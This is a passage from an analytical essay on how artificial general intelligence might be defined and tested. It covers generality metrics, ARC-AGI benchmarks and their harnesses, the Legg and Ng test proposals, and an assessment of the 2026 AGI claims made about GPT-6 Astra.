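Another approach looks at how one system's success falls as tasks get harder, without comparing it with other systems. On this view, a fully general system solves every task up to some level of difficulty, while a specialised one solves some very hard tasks but fails at easy ones.

The measure uses three quantities. *Capability* is the area under a graph of the system's success rate against difficulty. *Spread* captures how far its successes stray from a clean cut-off, and *generality* is one divided by the spread:

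*spread = √(capability × (2 × average difficulty of successes − capability))*

Take four systems, each facing equal numbers of tasks at every difficulty from 0 to 10. All of them solve half the tasks overall:

| System | Success from 0 to 5 | Success from 5 to 10 | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | 5 | 0 | unlimited |
| B | 80% | 20% | 5 | 3.2 | 0.32 |
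| C | 50% | 50% | 5 | 5 | 0.20 |
| D | 0% | 100% | 5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |

For system B, the average difficulty of its successes is 3.5, so the spread is √(5 × (7 − 5)) = √10, or about 3.2. This measure separates the four systems, which an average score would rate the same, and it doesn't require a reference group or a list of domains. Users can also see from it that a task's difficulty is a good guide to whether system A will manage the task, but no guide for system C.

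A program can be highly capable and still be less general than most people. For example, existing programs written to spot arithmetic patterns in puzzles that ask for the next letter in a series solve many of the harder puzzles but miss some easy ones that follow a different rule.

The measure needs a scale of difficulty that doesn't depend on the tested system's own results, or it can become circular again. If a tester ranked tasks by how often the system failed them, any system's success rate would fall fairly cleanly from easy tasks to hard ones, and the system would look general. The C-Test, which Legg and Hutter describe, rates letter series by the complexity of the pattern, taking into account both the length and the running time of a program that produces it. It gives "a, d, g, j" a complexity of 9 and "c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d" a complexity of 14. But nobody has a scale that covers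 both letter puzzles and tasks such as consoling a friend.

The set of tasks still matters. A program that solves every maze up to a certain difficulty has perfect generality on a test made only of mazes. The measure can show that a system does poorly on some of the tasks in a suite, but it can't show whether the suite leaves out tasks people face in life.

### Telling harmless circularity from damaging circularity

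Some circularity is unavoidable, since nobody can test for a property without an initial idea of what it is. It does no harm if evidence from outside the suite can correct that idea, as Regnault's comparisons corrected people's trust in mercury. It does damage when nothing outside the suite could change the verdict. A reader can find out which kind a suite has in three steps:

1. **Find the list.** Look for a published list of domains that predates the system's results and comes from somewhere other than the suite. If the builders changed it later, check that they said so and retested the systems they had already judged.
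2. **Make a prediction.** Ask what the system's score implies about tasks outside the suite, and have someone unconnected with the developer draw 30 of them at random from the same universe. If the claim is that the system can do 90% of such tasks, it should pass about 27. A system that really could do 90% would pass 21 or fewer only about once in 500 attempts.
3. **Watch the response to failure.** If the system passes only 21, the builders should withdraw the claim or revise the suite and test again. If they reply that the failed tasks were never part of general intelligence, the circle is the damaging kind.

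The random draw in step 2 also protects the builders. Without it, a critic could search through thousands of tasks for one embarrassing failure and declare the suite worthless.

Microsoft's claim about SuperGLUE fails the first step because no list of domains connected the benchmark's tasks to "general AI". Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI Score passes that step because its domains come mostly from CHC theory. Neither the AGI Score nor DeepMind's list of faculties has gone through the second step yet.

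## Testing with tasks that were not fixed in advance

A published list of tasks may always omit something important, and developers can train their systems on the tasks it includes. Some researchers have therefore proposed tests whose tasks are not chosen in advance.

### A benchmark that keeps growing

Morris and colleagues want a "living benchmark" that includes a procedure for proposing and agreeing on new tasks. Testers would run a system on the existing tasks, add some that the benchmark lacks, and repeat. A system that passed most of the tasks, including the additions, would count as general at that level, because any undiscovered failures should by then be too unusual to matter.

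The hard part is knowing when to stop. Morris and colleagues give no rule, but a method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed from their wartime codebreaking could supply one. The chance that the next observation will be of a kind nobody has seen yet is roughly:

*number of kinds seen exactly once / total number of observations*

Suppose testers add 400 tasks, sort the system's failures by cause, and find 12 causes, 8 of which came up only once. The chance that the next task will reveal a new cause is about 8/400, or 2%. If only 4 causes have come up exactly once after 2,000 tasks, the chance has fallen to about 0.2%, and the testers might agree to stop.

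This works only if the testers keep drawing tasks from the whole range of what people do. If they add only programming problems, new causes of failure will soon stop appearing, even though no one has tested whether the system can, for example, settle a quarrel. Someone also has to decide which additions to accept, and developers and critics will want different ones. Because the benchmark changes, every verdict must be reported with its date.

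### Legg's two-stage test

Legg, one of the paper's authors, has since proposed a test that ends with a deliberate hunt for failures. In Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), a podcast interview, Legg describes it as a way to recognise "minimal AGI", a system that can do at least the cognitive things that people can typically do. The test has two stages:

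1. Testers give the system a large suite of tasks, perhaps thousands, for which they know how people typically perform. A system that fails any of them fails the test.
2. A team then spends a month or two looking for a cognitive task that people can typically do and the system can't. The team may examine the system's inner workings. If it finds such a task, the system fails. If it finds none, Legg would accept the system as a minimal AGI for most practical purposes.

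A search can find rare weaknesses that a random sample would probably miss, because people who know where systems tend to fail can test those areas directly. Legg gave several examples from late 2025. Systems had trouble judging which of two cars in a picture was bigger when one was further away, and counting the lines that met at a point in a diagram. They were also poor at learning new skills over a long period, as anyone starting a job has to do.

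In an earlier interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, Legg explained why he uses people as the standard. The definition of universal intelligence leaves open the choice of reference machine, which determines how much weight each environment gets. Legg now thinks it is natural to favour environments like our own, because human intelligence is known to be possible and has changed the world. His answer is candid, but it makes the choice of tasks a matter of preference.

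The test also has to specify what share of adults must be able to do a task before it counts as something people can "typically" do. If the team may use any task that 95% of adults can do, an adult with an independent 95% chance at each would complete 100 such tasks without a failure only 0.6% of the time. A team with two months to search could therefore make almost any adult fail. This is awkward for Legg, who chose his bar partly because a higher one would require things that many people can't do. It would be fairer for the team to run the same search on several ordinary people and allow the system as many failures as the team finds in them.

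If a team searches for a system's weaknesses and finds none, how much that tells us depends on the team's skill. To measure that skill, the organisers could first give the team an older system with 40 known weaknesses. If the team finds 30 of them, it has about a 75% chance of finding each weakness. In a new system with three equally visible weaknesses, the team would miss all three less than 2% of the time, but if there were only one, it would miss it 25% of the time. A developer can also fix whatever the team finds and resubmit the system, so repeat attempts need new searchers.

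In the December 2025 interview, Legg gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028. He expected full AGI, which would match even exceptional human achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years after that, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. In November 2026 he put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. To score this forecast by Legg's own test, somebody would have to assemble the suite and pay for the search.

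### Ng's Turing-AGI Test

The computer scientist Andrew Ng (2026), in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, proposes giving the system a job instead of searching for failures with thousands of small puzzles. The test subject, either the AI system or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access and software such as a web browser and Zoom. A judge designs several days of work and doesn't reveal it in advance. For example, the subject might train as a call-centre operator and then take calls, receiving feedback throughout. The system passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

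Ng objects to existing tests because developers end up tuning their models to the published questions, at least indirectly, and because any fixed set of questions covers only a small part of intelligence. The original Turing test lets the judge ask anything, but it rewards deception. In the Loebner Prize, a contest based on it, programs did better if they imitated human typing errors.

The training period is the best part of this proposal because a new employee has to remember on Thursday what a supervisor explained on Monday. GDPval's self-contained requests never require this. A system that had only absorbed a lot of text about call centres would struggle if the judge invented a product and changed the returns policy halfway through the week.

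The proposal doesn't settle how many jobs a system must do. Passing as a call-centre operator is weak evidence that it could learn bookkeeping. By the earlier calculation, a system would have to pass on 29 randomly drawn jobs in a row to support the claim that it can do at least 90% of remote jobs. If each test takes five days, the human professionals alone would work a total of 145 days.

Even a test on one job can give an unclear result. If the system and the professional each take 200 calls and resolve about 80% of them, a gap of up to 8 percentage points could be due to chance. The judge would need many more calls or a rule for how large a gap still counts as matching the professional.

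### From skill to the efficiency of learning

Ng's test includes learning because jobs require it. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet made learning the definition. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, quote Chollet's wording: a system's intelligence is "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". The measure takes three things into account:

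- **Priors** are what the system has built in before it starts.
- **Experience** is the practice or data it receives.
- **Generalisation difficulty** is how far the test differs from that practice.

In simplified form:

*efficiency = difficulty of the generalisation / (priors + experience)*

Suppose two programs reach the same standard at a new card game, one after 20 hands and the other after 20,000. A test of skill would rate them equally, but by Chollet's measure the first is far more intelligent, unless its developers had already programmed in most of the strategy. The argument for measuring learning efficiency is that developers can produce skill at any known task with enough data or programming, as IBM did with chess.

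Psychologists similarly distinguish *crystallised* intelligence, which uses knowledge a person already has, from *fluid* intelligence, which deals with unfamiliar problems. Chollet built a benchmark to test fluid intelligence.

### What an ARC-AGI task looks like

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles on coloured grids. The solver sees three to five pairs of "before" and "after" grids, and has to work out the rule that turns one into the other and apply it to a new grid (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*). In one puzzle, the rule is to find a coloured checkerboard pattern on a grey background and copy only the pattern. In another, short red lines act as mirrors, and the solver draws diamond shapes symmetrically around them.

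The grids have at most 30 cells on each side and ten colours. The solver gets two attempts to get every cell right. The puzzles require only what developmental psychologists call *core knowledge*, such as counting, basic geometry and the idea that objects persist. Each puzzle has its own rule, and the organisers keep some puzzles private, so a system can't just look up answers it has seen.

ARC-AGI-2 kept this format but made the rules longer and more dependent on context. More than 400 people tried it. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* reports that typical people averaged 60%, and that each puzzle was solved by at least two people within two attempts. The often-repeated human score of 100% therefore describes what the group solved collectively. The two-person requirement is also easy to meet. If ten people try a puzzle that only 40% of people can solve, at least two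 of them will solve it about 95% of the time.

### Counting moves against people

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with simple video games that come without instructions. The player sees a 64×64 grid and a set of permitted actions, and has to discover what the objects do and what counts as winning. *Schema* (2026) reports 25 public games with 183 levels between them, 55 games that the organisers use for their own evaluations, and 55 for the private competition.

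The benchmark's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), measures intelligence by *action efficiency*, the number of moves a player needs to solve a game they haven't seen before. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the series, got the human figures by testing about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, participants earned $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed.

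A system that completes every level in no more moves than the human baseline scores 100%. The penalty for extra moves is quadratic, so a system that takes twice as many moves as the baseline gets a quarter of the credit for that level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. Suppose a game has three levels with weights of 1, 2 and 3. A system that matches the baseline on the first, takes twice as many moves on the second and never finishes the third scores (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0) / 6, or 25%.

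Under these rules, a system can get a low score even if it finishes every game. It would score 1% if it finished every level but always took ten times as many moves as people, the same score as a system that could hardly finish anything.

The human baseline for each level is the median number of moves among players who completed it, so people who gave up don't count. If only 30% of players finish a level, the median finisher has done better than 85% of everyone who tried. On hard levels, the baseline is therefore a higher standard than "the typical person".

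Using moves as the unit also favours machines in one respect, because a system can do an enormous amount of computing between two moves without losing any credit. *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that time, data, computing and risk are all resources a learner might use, and that reducing them to one number is an "opinionated decision".

### How quickly AI overtook each version

| Version | Released | Early AI scores | Later AI score |
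|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | below 20% until 2024 | over 96% by February 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 3% in April 2025 | 84.6% by February 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.51% in March 2026 | 99.9% in September 2026 |

In 2024 more than 1,430 teams entered a competition on ARC-AGI-1, and the top open-source system scored 53.5%. OpenAI's o3 then scored much higher, but cost about $4,500 per puzzle. GPT-5.2 Pro later scored 90.5% for under $12 per puzzle, although Vahdati and colleagues attribute much of the saving to running fewer attempts in parallel.

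*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in December 2026 four teams scored above 85% on ARC-AGI-2 with limited hardware and no internet access, and that the best reached 91.25%. The winner of the 2025 competition, which had similar limits, had scored only 24%, and early in 2026 high scores still seemed to require expensive models. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard using a compressed open-source model on four modest graphics processors.

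ARC-AGI-3 scores rose even faster, partly because of changes in the *harness*, the software that gives a model memory and tools during a test. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, report that the best score on the organisers' own games in July was 7.78%, by GPT-5.6 Sol. That month, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the same model scored three times as high once it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. GPT-6 Astra achieved the September score in the table using a harness with both features, and scored 62.7% with the standard harness.

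Zeng and colleagues scored 99% on the public games by having Claude models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan. They reran games that scored below 80 with a stronger model and kept the better result. Because of these reruns, the 99% is a poor measure of performance on a first attempt at a game, but it does show how much a harness can add.

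The gap in scores between harnesses remained in December. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with its provider's harness and 70.3% with the standard one, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models on equal terms, and the provider's harness to see what each model can do with the memory its maker designed. Both aims are sensible, but reporting only one score means choosing between them.

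### Why a perfect score doesn't prove AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it warned that a near-perfect score would not prove a system had this ability, and it repeated the warning after systems reached such a score. The benchmark's games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals, so they don't include situations like a client changing the brief or a committee failing to agree on what it wants.

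ARC Prize had made this point beforehand, but it wrongly expected systems to need many more moves than people even when they solved a game. Once the best models had learned how a game worked, they generally played it about as efficiently as people do. The benchmark therefore established that learning the rules of an unfamiliar game from few moves no longer separates people from machines.

A deeper limitation is that the organisers pick tasks that are hard for AI, which makes both the initial gap between AI and people and the later progress look larger. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives the principle behind every version as "easy for humans, hard for AI". Suppose people find 1,000 reasoning tasks easy, and a system can do 900 of them. If a new benchmark includes only the 100 tasks the system fails, the system scores 0%. A successor that can do the original 900 and half of the rest scores 50%,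 although the success rate across all 1,000 tasks has risen only from 90% to 95%.

Vahdati and colleagues found that all types of system scored two to three times lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1, and took this as a sign that the systems are fundamentally limited in combining several rules. Some of the drop must reflect real difficulty with longer rules. But a drop was also guaranteed, because the benchmark's builders set out to write puzzles that current systems would fail. Systems closed most of the gap within a year.

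Selecting tasks that AI fails is reasonable for ARC Prize's stated purpose of finding the remaining differences between AI and people. The process resembles Legg's second stage, carried out in public over several years but restricted to puzzles and games. As with Legg's test, an honest search that found no such differences would be more interesting than one that found some.

Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether systems can create genuinely new ideas. Most people would find that hard too, so this version may not fit the pattern of the earlier ones. If the new tasks are hard for people, failing them would no longer show that a system lacks something people typically have, and the test would be closer to a test of Legg's "full AGI".

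### Replacing AGI with speed of adaptation

Goldfeder and colleagues, including the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, would drop generality as a goal. They argue that people are specialists in what mattered for survival and mistake this for generality because they can't see their own blind spots. Even Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest chess player in history, plays badly compared with an ordinary chess program. The researchers instead propose "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", a system that can learn to outperform people at any task they can do and can also learn useful tasks they can't. They would measure it by how fast it acquires new skills.

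Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objects that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In his view, a brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have limited time and memory, and can handle only a tiny share of possible problems. That is true, but it doesn't count against definitions that only require a system to do what people do, and neither do the no-free-lunch theorems.

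They argue more convincingly that a checklist of skills never ends, because people can always invent another skill, while the speed of learning is a single quantity. Measuring that speed still requires several decisions, including what accuracy to require. Suppose one system reaches 80% accuracy at a new task in an hour but never gets past 85%, while another takes ten hours to reach 80% but eventually reaches 99%. The first learns faster if the target is 80%, but it never reaches a target of 95%. Speed alone would also reward prior training, because a system that already knows the task needs no time to learn it. Chollet's measure corrects for this by accounting for priors and experience.

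An average speed also depends on which tasks go into it. Goldfeder and colleagues limit tasks outside the human range to those with "utility", but say they have not precisely defined the term. They mention economic value and social agreement as possible ways to define it and leave the choice to others. Their system must also exceed people at everything people can do, so someone would still have to measure human performance.

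### Letting a generator choose

A computer program can also produce the tasks. AGI Society lists an early example, José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe's Anytime Universal Intelligence Test, which generates interactive environments and is meant to suit agents of very different speeds and abilities. A generator can supply a new task for every attempt, so no one can leak the questions, and no judge can pick one to make a particular company look bad.

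Whoever writes a task generator still decides in advance what kinds of task it can produce. A program that generates mazes can produce any number of new ones without testing whether a system can write a letter of condolence. Developers who obtain the generator can also use it for unlimited practice.

Human judges can draw on a wider range of tasks, but the result then depends on the judge. Suppose a system must pass five jobs in a row. One judge favours clerical jobs, each of which the system has a 95% chance of passing, and another favours jobs full of awkward conversations, where the chance is 60%. If the results are independent, the system passes all five jobs 77% of the time with the first judge and only 8% of the time with the second. Drawing jobs at random from an inventory such as O\*NET would remove this difference, but the choice of jobs would then depend on the inventory instead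 of the judge.

### What open testing does achieve

Even if these objections are right, the tests have a substantial advantage because developers cannot prepare for a known list of tasks. Scores on Mercor's private tasks suggested that some models had gained from training on GDPval's public ones, and an undisclosed test has no public tasks to train on.

The protection is weaker when developers know what kind of task to expect. The winners of the 2025 ARC competition never saw the private puzzles, but they trained their systems on hundreds of thousands of artificial ones in the same style. Frieder's 2026 system did not train on the test games either, but one of the selected entries for each competition used a model that had been trained with rewards (reinforcement learning) before the test began.

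How much this matters depends on the range of possible tasks. Someone who practises thousands of grid puzzles becomes good at grid puzzles. But if a judge may assign any job that a person can learn to do at a computer, the only way to prepare fully is to become able to learn all of them, which is the ability the test is meant to detect. Ng's proposal therefore protects against narrow preparation better than ARC-AGI does, provided that the judges use the whole range.

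Open tests make results harder to compare, because two systems that face different judges or different rounds of added tasks have taken different tests. Testers can reduce this problem by giving both systems, and some people, the same new tasks on the same day. They can also publish the rules for choosing judges, the range of permitted tasks and the date the search will end, while keeping the tasks secret. Developers would then know what their systems had to achieve but couldn't prepare them for the specific tasks.

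## Judging a claim: GPT-6 Astra in September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there," according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived*. He ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

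Brockman's other remarks were weaker. He said it was "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era had begun, and that people might later say it began around the time of this model. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said that Astra, the model before it or the one after it would probably "cross most people's AGI threshold". These remarks are about how people feel or what they will say later, so they would be hard to test even with an agreed definition of AGI.

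On 6 September, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived" and congratulated OpenAI, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia CEO Says GPT-6 Astra Brings AGI Closer*. He had already said "We've achieved AGI" in March, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* The test then was whether an AI could build a company worth $1 billion. In September, Huang was either repeating his earlier claim or using "AGI" in a different sense.

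Neither man named a definition, a test or a pass mark, as AGI Society pointed out in its review of 10 September. Press reports supplied different definitions. Fortune (2026) cited an OpenAI definition that covers *all* economically valuable work, although OpenAI's charter requires only *most* of it. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) used another OpenAI phrase, "generally smarter than humans".

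Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", and called the post an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Marcus also asked about Huang's financial incentive. OpenAI trained Astra on Nvidia's chips, so Huang gains from the model's reputation. That is a good reason to want a version of the claim that other people can check, though it doesn't make the claim false.

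In an early "hot take" quoted in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus noted that multiple reports suggested "a genuine advance". The argument was mostly about whether that advance should be called AGI.

### The clause that gave the word a price

For several years, a declaration of AGI would have had legal consequences. Willison (2026) traces the arrangement to 2019 in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. That year, OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, which would lose its commercial rights to the technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Under a later agreement, AGI would reportedly count as achieved when OpenAI had systems that could earn its earliest investors the maximum profits they were due, about $100 billion.

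OpenAI (2025) announced new terms in October of that year. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. An amendment that OpenAI (2026) announced the following April removed most of what had depended on the verdict:

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products | Exclusive until AGI; some rights continue through 2032 | Non-exclusive through 2032 |
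| Selling access to the models through cloud providers | Only through Microsoft's Azure until AGI | Through any provider |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a cap |

Willison concludes that the clause is no longer in effect. At the Astra briefing, a reporter asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. Brockman answered that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a New Stack report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

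Under the October terms, a formal declaration of AGI would have sent the claim to a panel, with large sums at stake. By September 2026, Brockman could say "we're there" without triggering a review. That may be only a small loss for science. If the contract still used the reported profit test, the panel would have ruled on how much money the systems could make, which is weak evidence of how many things they can do.

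### What the results measure

OpenAI published Astra's scores beside those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Test | What it covers | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | 97.6% | 83.0% |
| OSWorld 2.0, offline tasks | Operating a computer, with partial credit | 72.6% | 65.7% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Professional tasks | 59.3% | 53.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Work at a computer's command line | 57.9% | 37.3% |
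| AutomationBench | Professional work | 41.4% | 18.1% |

Astra has the familiar jagged profile, with near-perfect scores in mathematics and much lower ones on office work. But these figures don't show how it compares with people, because OpenAI's tables include scores only for AI models. Astra's 41.4% on AutomationBench could be higher or lower than skilled office workers would score.

The same tables make it hard to single out Astra as the first AGI. On Artificial Analysis's index of overall capability, Astra scored 61.2, just above Sol's 60.9 but below three Anthropic models, the best of which, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 65.7. Anyone who thinks Astra qualifies because of its overall ability should probably accept that those three models qualify too.

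Brockman's case rested more on computer use. Until recently, an AI system could work with a program only if somebody had written a connector for it, and many programs have none. A system that can read the screen and use the mouse and keyboard can attempt nearly anything a person does at a computer. Brockman described this to Stratechery as "almost this universal connector". This is a reasonable argument about generality, because computer use widens the range of tasks Astra can try, but the OSWorld and AutomationBench results show that it still fails many of them.

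### The same model at 62.7% and 99.9%

ARC-AGI-3, the set of video games without instructions, does have a human baseline. Astra has two official scores on the benchmark because ARC Prize ran the model in two harnesses.

A model plays a game by answering a long series of requests. In the standard harness, it can carry forward only the notes it writes, while the provider's harness also keeps its earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. A person playing under the standard harness's limits would start each move with a notepad but no memory of what they had been thinking.

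ARC Prize repeated the test at six settings for how much the model reasons before it acts:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Keeping the earlier reasoning mattered far more than adding new reasoning. With effort set to "none", Astra scored 34 points higher in OpenAI's harness than it did at full effort in the standard harness. The best run also cost less, at $18,817 compared with $26,098.

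Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the standard harness and Astra's did not, and admits that The Next Web's own launch coverage made the same comparison without saying so. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, about eight times Sol's score. The change of harness accounts for the other 37 points, but most of the improvement over Sol remains without it, so the article's title overstates the harness's effect.

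OpenAI's harness seems fairer for a comparison with people. The members of the public who set the baseline kept their train of thought from move to move, and OpenAI's harness let Astra do the same. With that harness and at the maximum setting, Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness. This view has some merit, since a worker on a long project has to judge what is worth writing down. But the human players did not face this requirement, and a tester who imposes it should disclose that difference.

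### Which system is on trial

An internal OpenAI model stronger than Astra found the company's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, and Astra only put it into checkable form. Because the proof came out within days of the AGI claims, it is easy to credit it to Astra by mistake. AGI Society rightly concludes that Astra cannot necessarily do alone what several systems can do together. The proof is strong evidence of what AI could do in September 2026, but much weaker evidence of what Astra, the product Huang was congratulating, could do.

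"Astra" can refer to either the model as OpenAI tested it or the public version. OpenAI ran its tests in a research environment, reported the best result at any reasoning setting, and removed the production safeguards for some of the cybersecurity tests. The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks, such as writing code to show that a software flaw is exploitable. "Levels of AGI" proposes judging a model's potential rather than its deployment, and by that principle these refusals shouldn't count against Astra, because it has the ability. But they do matter to a customer who needs such a task done.

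A checkable claim would therefore specify the model, harness, settings and safeguards. The fairest candidate to test against the definitions below is Astra with OpenAI's own memory features, because that is close to what people use.

### The verdict under each definition

| Definition | Verdict on Astra | What decides it or is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's view | Yes, and so were the chatbots of 2023 | Breadth is enough |
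| "Levels of AGI", Competent | Not established | A comparison with skilled adults on a representative set of tasks, and a figure for "most" |
| AGI Score of 100 | Not established, and doubtful | Scores in the ten domains, and a decision on whether saved notes count as memory |
| Above the human median in DeepMind's ten faculties | No verdict possible | Results for Astra and a representative sample of adults on the same tests |
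| OpenAI's charter | Not established | A decision on physical work and on how to weight jobs, and results against workers across those jobs |
| Marcus–Brundage tasks, eight of ten | Not yet | A ruling from the judges, due only after 2027 |

**Levels of AGI.** The most useful evidence here is the Remote Labor Index, where evaluators judged Astra's work to be acceptable and at least as good as the freelancer's on 20.83% of projects. A system exactly at the median of people with the relevant skills, the threshold for Competent, would match or beat a randomly chosen one about half the time. Astra's result would fit a Competent system only if roughly four in five of the freelancers were better than that median. This is possible, since clients had picked and paid them, but it is a strong assumption. The result therefore counts against rating Astra Competent at commissioned design, video and data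 work. It doesn't settle whether Astra is Competent at most cognitive tasks, since it does many others far better.

**The AGI Score.** With a pass mark of 100, a system fails if it is weak in a single domain, and GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories. Forrester's analysts observe that what Astra learned in the ARC games "dies with the run". However, OpenAI has added an experimental feature to its coding tool, Codex, that lets Astra keep notes and search its earlier work once its context window fills up. Brockman told Stratechery that whether a system remembers through a scratchpad or through changes to its network is a mere detail. Hendrycks and colleagues are warier of such substitutes. Whether a system with good notes should earn the marks for memory is a choice about how to define AGI, which more testing of Astra can't settle.

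**DeepMind's ten faculties.** The ARC games give some evidence about learning and problem solving, but almost none about social cognition, because players never have to persuade or cooperate with anyone. A system could be far above the median in nine faculties and fail on the tenth, so good results in two don't show that it would do well in the others.

**OpenAI's charter.** If "economically valuable work" includes cleaning, nursing and building, no one could test the claim until Astra had a capable robot body. If it means only work at a computer, GDPval would be the obvious evidence, but OpenAI did not include it in the launch results. The Remote Labor Index figure suggests that Astra does not meet the definition, but it covers only one part of the market. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) quotes a more basic objection from Rebecca Johnson, who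 works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, that what counts as valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. The same machine could therefore meet the definition in one economy but not in another.

Marcus said that no AI was known to have done any of the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage, but as a party to the bet he is not a neutral judge. Forrester complains that Marcus, who also helped write the AGI Score definition, had switched to a list on which several tasks look more like superintelligence. The complaint is fair for Nobel-calibre discoveries, but not for following a new film. The stakes show how confident Brundage was. Marcus agreed to give $2,000 to charity if AI succeeds, and Brundage agreed to give $20,000 if it doesn't. In money terms, Brundage's side is worth taking only if the chance of success is above 20,000 / 22,000, or about 91%.

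So only the view that requires breadth alone gives a clear yes, and Astra's release did not change that answer. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* reports a similar pattern from before Astra. It uses evidence from 2024 and 2025 to judge the claim that AI systems are already AGIs because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim could be certified under a definition based on task performance, but was not under those based on psychological profiles or learning efficiency. The economic definition gave no answer without evidence that AI was replacing labour. One researcher chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so this is an illustration and not an independent test.

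### The case that AGI is already here

Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, makes a serious argument for the permissive view in an interview reported in Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. He suggests that language is an "AGI-complete" task. A model trained only to predict the next word has to learn grammar and a great deal about the world, and can then attempt an open-ended range of requests. Where it is weak, it can call on other programs. One objection is that language is a separate faculty in people, and someone who loses it through brain damage may still play chess or compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language and reasoning are not so cleanly divided in language models.

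In a 2026 comment in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks also argued that current language models already have general intelligence by reasonable standards. They stress that general intelligence does not require perfection or mastery of every field, because no person has either. This is a good answer to critics who think any failure rules out general intelligence, but it is less helpful when the failure is an inability to learn. A physicist who can't speak Mandarin is still generally intelligent partly because they could learn it over a few years, and that reasoning doesn't apply to a system that keeps nothing from one job to the next.

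In Musser's article, Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, makes the related objection that a truly intelligent system would be much more compact than a person and would learn better from far less reading, whereas current models need most of the internet. This is close to Chollet's view that intelligence is efficiency in learning. The standard is coherent but stricter than matching people at tasks, since a machine could do everyone's job and still not meet it.

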